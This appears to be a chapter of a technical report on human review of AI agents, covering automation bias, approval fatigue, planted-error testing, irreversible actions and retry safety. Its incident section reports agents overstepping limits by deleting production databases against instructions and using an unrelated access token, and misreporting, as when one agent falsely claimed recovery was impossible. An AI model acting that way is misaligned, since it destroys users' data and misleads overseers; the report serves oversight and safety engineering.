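Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for but not found, and which sources it had ignored. A record of its actions shows this poorly because it leaves out the pages the agent never opened.

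### Trust in passing tests

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for independent evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied it in 36 programmers, who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied tests in two others. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the tests. Participants were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

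Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They easily recognized faulty code when the tests failed, so a passing test seems to have reassured them despite the warning. But the silent defects were also subtler, which probably explains part of the difference.

Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while frequent agent users did no better than other participants. The rate also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so a single overall rate is a poor guide to how often people catch a particular kind of error.

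Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence was. Thoroughness averaged 4.1 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they didn't. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. Practice may account for some of the improvement, but telling reviewers what they missed is easy enough to be worth trying.

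### Frequent prompts and rare errors

*Approval fatigue* sets in when people see so many requests for permission that they stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of it. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in which the agent needed their approval to run commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it.

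The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain this decline, but people who approve quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic published the result to support an automatic check that replaces most of these requests. The check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

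People may also miss errors because errors are rare and people come to expect good work. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence: participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the group with a correct task in between had only six people.

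Of the three experiments, detection was highest in the one where half of the answers were wrong and lowest in the one with a single dangerous command per session. This fits the explanation that people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, but the tasks and the time available also differed greatly. A direct test would show comparable reviewers the same errors at different frequencies.

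### What approval rates show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Neither number shows that users were careless. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse those 10 and approve 99%, while a reviewer who refused 30 at random would approve 97% and usually catch none of the dangerous ones.

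Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read some requests closely. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off, which is clearer evidence that people stop checking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

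That is plausible, but not every interruption is a caught error. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An agent that doesn't wait for approval also gives its user more opportunities to interrupt. The data don't show how many errors went unnoticed.

### How developers supervise agents

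Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of them at Microsoft. They identified four kinds of oversight work:

- *A priori control*: setting limits before the agent starts, such as a list of things it must never delete.
- *Co-planning*: working out a plan with the agent and dividing the task into small parts.
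- *Real-time monitoring*: watching the agent work and stopping it if necessary.
- *Post hoc review*: checking and correcting the finished work.

The developers rarely watched their agents work, which doesn't fit well with Anthropic's description of active monitoring. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that watching was unnecessary because the tasks were small and the agent finished quickly. Developers who now leave agents running for hours may behave differently.

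When developers reviewed an agent's work after it finished, they took several shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan instead of its code, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, because every line "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when their results agreed, although different models often make the same mistakes.

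One developer instead read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked. The shortcuts save a lot of time but make the reviewer depend on the agent they are supposed to check.

### The reviewer in an event tree

In a THERP event tree, the first branch would be whether the agent's result is right, and the second whether the reviewer catches a wrong one. Let *a* be the share of errors that leave no sign in the material the reviewer reads, and *k* the chance of missing an error that does leave a sign. The reviewer misses all of the hidden errors and a fraction *k* of the others:

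P(miss) = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*

This is Yang and Park's version of THERP's dependence equations, with the share of hidden errors as the degree of dependence. The table compares three reviewers using invented values of *a*.

| What the reviewer examines | Hidden errors (*a*) | Misses if *k* = 20% | Misses if *k* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | 70% | 76% | 73% |
| The agent's full record | 30% | 44% | 37% |
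| The files, with the reviewer's own tests | 5% | 24% | 14.5% |

If the agent gets 100 of 1,000 tasks wrong, the first reviewer accepts 76 wrong results and the third accepts 24, though both are equally careful. Opening the files helps far more than reading the summary twice as carefully, which would catch only three more errors, or having a second person read the same summary, which would reduce the 76 to 71 at best.

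Rerunning the agent's tests exposes a false report that they passed, but it doesn't reveal requirements that the tests leave out. A rerun would not have exposed any of the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, so participants had to study the code or try their own inputs to find them.

Anthropic's planted commands allow a rough estimate of dependence between people and the automatic check. Testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the check blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it let through. If *k* is the testers' miss rate on the blocked commands, 85.4%, then

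*a* = (110 − 116 × 0.854)/(116 × 0.146) ≈ 0.65

This is above THERP's high level of 0.5, but with only six refusals, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.9. Some commands may look harmless to both people and models, which would produce the same pattern. Adding a person's decision to the automatic check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A reviewer could judge an agent's work more independently by inspecting the changed files and forming an opinion before reading the agent's summary. Anthropic similarly removes the agent's explanations from what its automatic check reads, so that they can't lead it to approve an action.

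### Displays that link to the evidence

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a review display that relies less on the agent's summary. The software groups pieces of code, or the agent's messages and tool results, by activity without using a language model. It also links each piece to its source. A language model acting as a monitor then compares this evidence with the task's requirements and picks out decisions for the user to verify.

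To test the method, they made 500 changes to working software, five in each of 100 projects. Each change altered a documented behavior but still passed the existing tests. They scored eight models from 0 to 1 on finding the changed code and explaining what had changed. Giving the models the organized evidence instead of the project files themselves raised every model's score for locating the changed lines by 0.05 to 0.23, but raised scores for explaining the change by less than 0.05. So the display shows a reviewer where to look, but understanding the change is still difficult.

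In one demonstration, an agent tested its connection to an online service, and the test passed. The monitor found that the test had used a saved response, so nobody yet knew whether the live connection worked. A person who read only "test passed" would have had no reason to suspect this.

Sun and colleagues didn't measure how many errors human reviewers catch with this display. It would be worth measuring this before relying on the display, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested one that also linked claims to evidence, and it didn't change the detection rate.

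### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A team can measure its reviewers' detection rate by planting known errors in the work they check. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends this and suggests comparing the rate under the normal workload with the rate when reviewers have plenty of time. If reviewers catch 80% with plenty of time but 40% under the normal workload, they have too much to review. If they catch 40% either way, they probably need better evidence or more expertise.

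The detection rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and find 30 real ones over the same period. There were probably about 30/0.6 = 50 real errors, so reviewers missed about 20. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones, so it is better to copy past mistakes than to invent obvious ones.

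Estimating reviewers' detection rate precisely takes a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, it runs from about 50% to 70%.

Planting errors can also change how people review. Reviewers who learn about each planted error immediately may be more careful for a while, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants seem to have been after a visible failure. The extra care is good for the work, but it makes the measured catch rate higher than the rate on ordinary days. The harness also has to stop a planted error from taking effect if the reviewer approves it.

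### Frequent approvals or fewer, better-informed reviews

The best argument for frequent approval is that it lets a person stop a bad action before it happens. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing outputs doesn't reliably catch agents' errors and that nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance. People therefore need to supervise while the agents are working. A finished program may look fine even if the agent sent a password to an outside service while writing it.

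Frequent approval can be worthwhile even if people catch few errors, because each decision takes seconds and a single refusal might prevent a disaster. Engineers working on their own systems would also probably catch more errors than paid testers with nothing at stake. An early version of Anthropic's automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic acknowledged that the check was arguably worse than careful manual approval of every action.

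People have trouble staying careful through hundreds of requests. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check also blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers refused. If the testers had reviewed only the commands it flagged, they would have missed just six of the commands they refused, even if they had paid no more attention.

Reviewers would probably pay more attention if they saw only the actions a filter had flagged, because dangerous actions would no longer be so rare. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the filter flags nine of them along with 1% of the safe ones. A reviewer then sees about 109 actions instead of 10,000, and one in 12 is dangerous instead of one in 1,000. The tenth dangerous action runs without review, so the team should also check a random sample of unflagged actions to find out what the filter misses.

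Reviewers can use the time saved to check plans and results with the files open. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend letting automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and limiting how much each person has to review. They also recommend reserving some decisions for people so that reviewers keep the skills they need.

For routine actions, the evidence favors fewer, better-informed reviews, but none of these studies compared them with more frequent reviews using the same reviewers and the same total time. The closest comparison comes from real Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check, but people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes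 changes to live systems.

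## Deleted production databases: review before actions that cannot be undone

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's *production* database, which held its users' live data. In April 2026, another agent did the same at a different company. Mistakes like these are rare, but one can do more harm than hundreds of ordinary errors. A team that reviews only where errors are frequent would miss these rare ones.

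### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an application with an agent from Replit, a service that writes programs from plain descriptions. According to SaaStr, Lemkin declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything, but it kept making changes. When some of its database queries returned nothing, it ran destructive commands. Testing and live data shared one database, so the commands deleted 1,206 live executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

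The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and Replit had no way to enforce it, so repeating it added little protection. Replit also saved checkpoints, and restoring one reversed database changes too, according to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack. But the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback worked, though Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. The data would have been permanently lost only if Lemkin had believed the agent and given up on recovering it, even though the destructive commands had seemed irreversible. Replit soon began separating test and live databases. According to its documentation, the editor now keeps using the development database after an application goes live.

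### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, describes the deletion in detail in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to April 24. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6.

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the test system when it found that a login credential didn't match.
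2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway.
3. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, which was gone in nine seconds.

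Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own rules both warned against destructive commands. Railway kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, but the agent used Railway's programming interface (API), which deleted them immediately. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, Railway staff explained this difference to another customer, who lost a volume eleven days before PocketOS did.

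PocketOS's regular backups were in the same volume as the data, so one request deleted both (a common-cause failure). The two sets of written rules had a similar weakness, since an agent that ignores one may well ignore the other.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, but on Saturday people arrived to collect cars from its customers, who had no record of the bookings. On Sunday, Crane reported that Railway's chief executive had stepped in and restored the data within 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway had separate off-site backups for disasters such as a data-center failure, as its employee explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). The data could therefore still be recovered after the deletion request, but no backup could undo the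 disruption on Saturday.

Both agents wrote explanations afterward, and Cursor's agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system. Such explanations are weak evidence of the cause, because a model can write a plausible but false account of its own mistake, and Replit's agent was wrong even about the rollback.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that another company's backups saved only part of its data after Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test one. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

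### Two ways to rank the steps of a task

A step's expected harm is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm the error would do. Risk analysts compare steps using two *importance measures*. *Risk reduction worth* is how much the total risk would fall if a step never failed, and *risk achievement worth* is how much it would rise if the step always failed. Analysts often express both as ratios, but the table gives them in dollars for an invented task in which an agent updates a small company's customer records.

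| Step | Chance of error | Harm per error | Fall in risk if it never failed | Rise in risk if it always failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type new addresses | 25% | $20 | $5 | $15 |
| Merge duplicate records | 5% | $200 | $10 | $190 |
| Email customers about new prices | 1% | $2,000 | $20 | $1,980 |
| Delete an old test database | 0.1% | $15,000 | $15 | $14,985 |

If the harms simply add up, the expected harm is $50 per run. The email ranks first by risk reduction, and the deletion ranks first by risk achievement. Typing ranks last on both measures, although it goes wrong 250 times as often as the deletion.

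Even a perfect check can save no more than the fall in risk. If a review costs $6 of someone's time, checking the addresses loses money even if the reviewer catches every error. Checking the deletion is worthwhile even if the reviewer catches only 54% of errors, the rate in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, because it prevents about $8 of expected harm.

The risk depends heavily on the error rate. A team that had seen 100 runs without a mistaken deletion still couldn't rule out a rate of 3%. At that rate, the expected harm from the deletion alone would be $450, nine times the original total for the whole task. PocketOS similarly underestimated the probability of a deletion, because it didn't know that its domain token could delete anything.

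### Lowering the chance or the harm

A gate makes a wrong action less likely to go ahead, while *soft deletion*, which hides the data but keeps it for a while, reduces the harm if it does. If soft deletion cut the cost of a mistaken deletion in the invented task from $15,000 to $500, the expected harm would fall from $15 to 50 cents. Even an agent that always deleted the wrong database would cause only $500 of harm each time.

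Crane wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that the agent can't complete itself, such as a code sent by text message. The reviewer also needs to know what the action would affect. If Cursor's agent had asked to delete "the test volume", a person might well have approved. A check at Railway could have shown the reviewer which live service was using the volume.

Separate test and live databases would have prevented the Replit deletion. PocketOS already had separate systems, but its token worked in both, so the credentials have to be separate too.

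Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab says customers could limit a token to a single project or environment, but admits that Railway didn't make this option obvious. Even with that limit, a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the live database, because the limit restricts where a token works but not what it can do there.

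Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced a week after the incident that volumes deleted through the API would also remain recoverable for 48 hours. Keeping a deleted volume can block other work, as in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, where a customer couldn't restart a service because the volume still took up space. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, another customer reconnected a deleted volume but couldn't read its data, so a team should practice recovery before it needs it. The 48-hour window can also be too short, because if an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening, the window ends on Sunday evening, before anyone returns to work.

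For some actions that cannot be undone, a *compensating action* can offset the harm. A refund returns the customer's money, but the charge may already have caused them to miss another payment. A correction can follow a wrong email, but the recipients have still read the original. Being able to compensate is therefore a reason to accept a small risk, but it is a poor substitute for a gate before the action when the harm would be large.

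### Why a restored agent can pay twice

Suppose a harness saves a checkpoint at 10:00 and the agent pays a supplier $400 at 10:05. At 10:10 something goes wrong, and the harness returns the agent to the checkpoint. The agent's record now shows the invoice as unpaid, so it pays again, which is the right action given that record. The first payment is in the bank's records, which the checkpoint doesn't cover.

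After PocketOS restored its old backup, its newer customers no longer had accounts in the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

One solution is to keep a log of outside actions that survives the restore. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) describes AgentRewind, a system that replays the logged results of outside calls when it rewinds an agent, instead of making the calls again.

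Another solution is an *idempotency key*, a label attached to a request. The service acts on each key only once and returns the original result if the same key arrives again. The restored agent has to use the same key as before, because a new one would allow a second payment. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) calculates the key from the task and the details of the request, so a repeated request always gets the same one. But two intended payments with identical details would count as one.

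### Tests of duplicated actions

An agent can pay twice even without a restore. If the connection fails after the bank has made the payment but before the confirmation arrives, the agent sees only a timeout and can't tell whether to try again.

Sah and colleagues tested how agents recover from such faults. They ran each task with and without a fault, and judged recovery only on tasks the agent had completed without one. Despite the benchmark's name, they didn't test checkpoints or compensating actions, partly because nobody can take a snapshot of a remote payment service. The table shows how often Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered on four of the tasks.

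| When the call failed | Repeat the call | Check first, then repeat if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before changing anything | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

Partial changes were the hardest to repair. Checking first helped on only one of the four tasks, a cloud deployment. On another, knowing what had gone wrong wasn't enough, because a leftover lock file blocked every new attempt.

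Across all 12 tasks, repeating the call after a lost confirmation worked only 21% of the time. When Sah and colleagues made every service accept idempotency keys, the success rate rose to 97%, with no duplicates. The difference is very large, although 12 tasks is a small sample.

Li tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email and similar work, and told them to do everything exactly once. When a confirmation got lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked whether it had already happened.

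Both studies tested Gemini 3.8 Flash. It duplicated actions in 66% of Sah and colleagues' runs when failed calls were automatically repeated, but in 14% of Li's runs with lost confirmations, misleading errors or half-finished batches. The tasks differed, but automatic retries probably explain part of the gap. When Li added them to the harness, the share of runs that completed every action exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

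Checking whether an action went through doesn't help if the original request is still in transit. The six strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs in that situation, and even the best, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 25%. When the network delivered a request twice, they duplicated the action in 74% of runs because they saw no error.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests, because the agent can't tell a lost request from one that will arrive in an hour. The agent has to resend the request at some point, or the task will never finish if the original was lost. If the original arrives after that, the service carries out both.

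Waiting before checking works if the longest possible delay is short and known. When requests arrived 90 seconds late, a two-minute wait gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait gave the right result in only 84% of runs and stretched the average run to 50 minutes. With idempotency keys on every service and a harness that attached them, 94% of runs were right and the average run took a minute and a half.

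Asking a person also helped. When a service offered no way to look up an action, the strongest models asked a simulated operator in 87% of runs with a fault, and duplicated the action in only 13%. They duplicated 28% to 31% of comparable actions they could look up. The simulated operator always knew what had happened, which a real one might not, but an uncertain payment is still a good time to involve a person. That person should check the payment records, because agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

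Both studies used simulated services, so these rates may not hold for live systems. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) notes that evidence for recovery is often incomplete or comes only from settings that researchers can reset.

### Actions that nobody listed

A review gate works only if it covers the dangerous action, and the PocketOS case shows how hard that action can be to predict. Nobody planning a routine task in a test system would have listed deleting the production database with the domain token as a step to review.

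It is safer to list what the agent may do freely and require human approval for everything else. Removing dangerous commands also helps. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the database tool Prisma 8 no longer has a reset command, though an agent with full access to the database could presumably still delete it another way. The extra approval requests can tire reviewers, so the team should add more kinds of action to the list as it confirms that it can undo them.

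Public descriptions of agents seldom give enough detail to judge whether their actions can be undone. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 papers and other documents and found a clear account of recovery in only two. Some of the other systems may have recovery methods that the documents don't describe. Shi and DiFranzo recommend reviewing actions that are hard to reverse, are very uncertain, or affect people other than the user.

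Harm can also build up from many small actions that each look reversible. Suppose a company requires approval for any refund over $50, and an agent wrongly issues 100 refunds of $40. It pays out $4,000 without ever needing approval. A $500 limit on total refunds would stop it after the twelfth. A harness can set similar limits on records changed or emails sent.

Reversible changes also become harder to undo as other people act on them. A shop can restore 2,000 wrong prices in a minute, but it can't take back the orders that customers placed in the meantime. A running limit therefore works best with regular reviews of the accumulated changes.

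Neither would stop a single disastrous action that nobody foresaw. To recover from one, a team needs backups that the agent's credentials can't delete. Railway's off-site copies saved PocketOS's data, even though Railway had made them for hardware failures and natural disasters.

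## A coding agent's release task: a full reliability analysis with numbers

This worked example combines these methods, from listing the steps to placing human review. Its error rates, times and costs are all invented, and a team would need to replace them with its own measurements.

A coding agent has to fix a bug in a billing library that other companies use, then release the new version. The job takes 60 steps:

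- *Planning* (3 steps): the agent reads the bug report, looks for the cause and writes a plan. Each step has a 2% error rate.
- *Working* (55 steps): it edits code and runs tests. It can undo any of these steps, and each has a 0.5% error rate.
- *Release* (2 steps): it publishes the new version to a public registry and emails customers to tell them to upgrade. It can't undo either action, and each has a 1% error rate.

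These rates count only errors that the agent doesn't repair by itself.

### The event tree

The chance of a run without any error is

0.98³ × 0.995⁵⁵ × 0.99² ≈ 0.941 × 0.759 × 0.980 ≈ 0.70

Each row of the table is one path through the event tree.

| Planning | Working | Release | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 70.0% |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 1.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Either | 22.7% |
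| Wrong | Right | Either | 4.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Either | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to 28.6%, the share of runs that reach the release with an error already in the work.

A wrong plan may also make later errors more likely. Suppose it doubles the error rate of the working steps to 1%. Runs with a wrong plan would then contain 0.55 working errors on average instead of 0.275. The share of runs with at least one error would stay at 28.6%, because runs with a wrong plan already count, but the agent would have more errors to fix.

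Dependence between the agent and its reviewer has a much larger effect. Suppose a person reviews the work just before the release. If they judge independently and miss 10% of faulty runs, they let 2.9% of all runs through with an error. At THERP's high level of dependence, they miss 55% of faulty runs and let 15.7% of all runs through with an error. The higher miss rate may be more realistic for a reviewer who relies on the agent's own summary, since people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study missed 46% of wrong answers.

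### Which steps matter most

Suppose a faulty fix costs $1,000 in support and corrections once customers have it, and a wrong release action, such as publishing a file that contains a password, costs $20,000.

| Steps | Expected harm per step | Expected harm for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (3) | $20 | $60 |
| Working (55) | $5 | $275 |
| Release (2) | $200 | $400 |

Working steps are individually the least dangerous, but the 55 of them together cause more expected harm than the planning steps. Automatic tests are a good way to check them because the tests can run after every edit without using a reviewer's time.

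Release actions are worth checking separately because a reviewer who approves the code may never look at the command that publishes it. Suppose reading the exact list of files and the list of email recipients takes two minutes, and a reviewer's time costs $2 a minute. If this check catches 90% of release errors, it prevents about $360 of expected harm for $4. A reviewer who misses 55% of those errors would still prevent $180 of expected harm.

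### Five ways to place the reviews

The next table compares ways to catch errors in the first 58 steps. It leaves out errors in the release actions. At each review, a person checks all the work so far, which takes five minutes plus 15 seconds for every step since the last review. If the reviewer finds an error, the agent returns to the first wrong step and redoes everything from there without new errors. Each redone step costs $1. If the reviewer finds a faulty fix right after the release, the harm is $500 instead of $1,000.

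| Reviews | Released with an undetected error, reviewer misses 10% | Same, reviewer misses 55% | Reviewer minutes | Steps redone | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 28.6% | 0 | 0 | $286 |
| End only (after step 60) | 28.6% | 28.6% | 20 | 9.5 | $207 |
| Every 20 steps (20, 40, 60) | 9.6% | 16.8% | 30 | 4.2 | $117 |
| After planning and before release (3, 58) | 2.5% | 14.6% | 24.5 | 6.7 | $80 |
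| All of these (3, 20, 40, 58, 60) | 1.0% | 8.9% | 40 | 3.2 | $88 |

The steps redone and the costs are averages per run, assuming a reviewer who misses 10%. They exclude the time needed to check the repairs.

A review at the end can't stop a faulty release, though it shortens the time customers spend with one. The 20-step schedule has a similar flaw, because its last review, at step 60, comes two steps too late. Moving it to step 58 would cut undetected errors from 9.6% to 1.0% and the total cost from $117 to $73, a lower cost than any placement in the table. An evenly spaced schedule should therefore always include a review just before the first action that can't be undone.

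The planning review costs $10 but saves only about $6 in harm and repeated work, so dropping it and keeping only the review before the release would lower the total cost to $77. The planning review becomes worthwhile if the error rate in planning is above about 3% per step.

### What changes the ranking

| Change to the inputs | Cheapest of the five | Next cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| No change | After planning and before release, $80 | All, $88 |
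| Automatic tests catch half of working errors | After planning and before release, $66 | All, $84 |
| A faulty fix costs $10,000 | All, $136 | After planning and before release, $301 |
| A faulty fix costs $100 | None, $29 | After planning and before release, $58 |
| The agent makes a tenth as many errors | None, $33 | After planning and before release, $52 |
| Reviewer misses 55%, with a new chance at each review | All, $154 | Every 20 steps, $195 |
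| Reviewer misses 55%, and never finds an error missed once | After planning and before release, $213 | Every 20 steps, $244 |

Five reviews become cheaper overall than two when a faulty fix costs more than about $1,400. If a faulty fix costs less than about $210, skipping review is cheapest. These thresholds apply only to errors in the work. Reading the publishing command would still be worthwhile, because a mistake there costs $20,000.

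The last two rows have the same miss rate but lead to opposite advice, because repeated reviews catch lapses of attention but not a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares with the agent. If they share a misunderstanding, five reviews would let through about 16% of runs with an error, the same as one review before the release. The team should then use the extra time to check different evidence, such as the original bug report or a test on a customer's data.

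### Measuring the agent's error rates

A team can replace the invented rates by running the agent on past release tasks in a copy of its system and having reviewers mark the first error in each run. The error rate is the number of first errors divided by the total number of steps up to and including them. Steps after the first error don't count, because that error may have influenced them.

Suppose 100 runs contain 294 planning steps, counting each run only up to its first error, and 6 of those steps are errors. The estimated error rate is 2.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8% to 4.4%. A planning review becomes worthwhile at 3%, which is inside that interval, so 100 runs aren't enough to decide whether to have one. For the working steps, 23 first errors in 4,540 steps would give a rate of 0.5%, with an interval from about 0.3% to 0.8%.

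A program can easily find the point where two runs start to differ, and Bjarnason and colleagues use this point to study randomness in agents. But two runs can differ without either being wrong, so somebody still has to label the errors.

Errors in the release actions are harder to measure because they are rarer. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. So 300 perfect trials can't rule out the 1% rate in the example. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 perfect trials. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that the usual formula gives a standard error of zero when every run succeeds, which can look like proof that the agent never fails.

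They also show why running the same tasks again is no substitute for testing new ones. If a team runs *N* attempts at each of *M* tasks, the variance of its average success rate is

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task/*N*)/*M*

Running more attempts per task reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation between attempts at the same task. In a simulated example, 20 tasks with 20 attempts each had an average success rate of 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points. Even unlimited attempts at those 20 tasks would have left a standard error of about 7 points when estimating how the agent does on other tasks.

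### Succeeding every time

Repeated attempts do help to answer another question, which is how consistently the agent completes a given task. *Pass^k* is the chance that it succeeds in all of *k* attempts. If *c* of *n* test runs succeeded, the standard estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any *k* runs:

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

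If six of eight runs succeeded, the estimated chance that four attempts would all succeed (pass^4) is 15/70, or 21%. Raising 75% to the fourth power gives 32%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates on average. For many tasks, a team should calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Li, Ko and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Programs checked the final records instead of relying on the agent's report.

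| Model | Average success rate | Succeeded in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% of tasks |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% of tasks |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% of tasks |

If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on only about 0.03% of them. Its failures are therefore concentrated on particular tasks, and sending those tasks to a person would prevent many of the failures. Qwen succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks, so it can do most of them, but not dependably. Retries or votes might help it more, if a program can recognize a correct result before the agent changes any live records.

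Researchers can also check whether an agent ever gets the failed step right. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests 12 models three times each on aircraft emergency procedures. When a model skipped a required step in a failed run, it did that step in at least one other run of the same task 44% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Many of these omissions look like slips, which a checklist could catch. By contrast, in one category of *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right on any task. Another attempt is unlikely to help on those tasks.

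*Bank-World* (2026) notes that pass^k predicts future results only if the new attempts are independent and use the same task and setup.

### Finding harmful failures with fewer tests

Testing every task equally often can waste much of a small testing budget. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) tried to find the most harmful failures with as few runs as possible. They used 824 recorded runs of an older model, GPT-4o, on 70 airline tasks. They scored each task's impact as 5 if it involved an irreversible action, 4 if it changed something and required payment or confirmation, 3 if it made any other change, and 1 if the agent only looked something up.

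The method chooses which task to test next by multiplying each task's impact score by a plausible failure rate, drawn at random from the range that fits the results so far, so tasks with uncertain failure rates still get some tests. It also uses features of each task, such as whether it involves a payment, to predict failures before the first run. With 50 runs, it found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that someone who knew all the results could have found. Testing all tasks equally found 25%. A simpler rule that mostly picked the task with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate found 82%, so a team could get most of the benefit without the full method.

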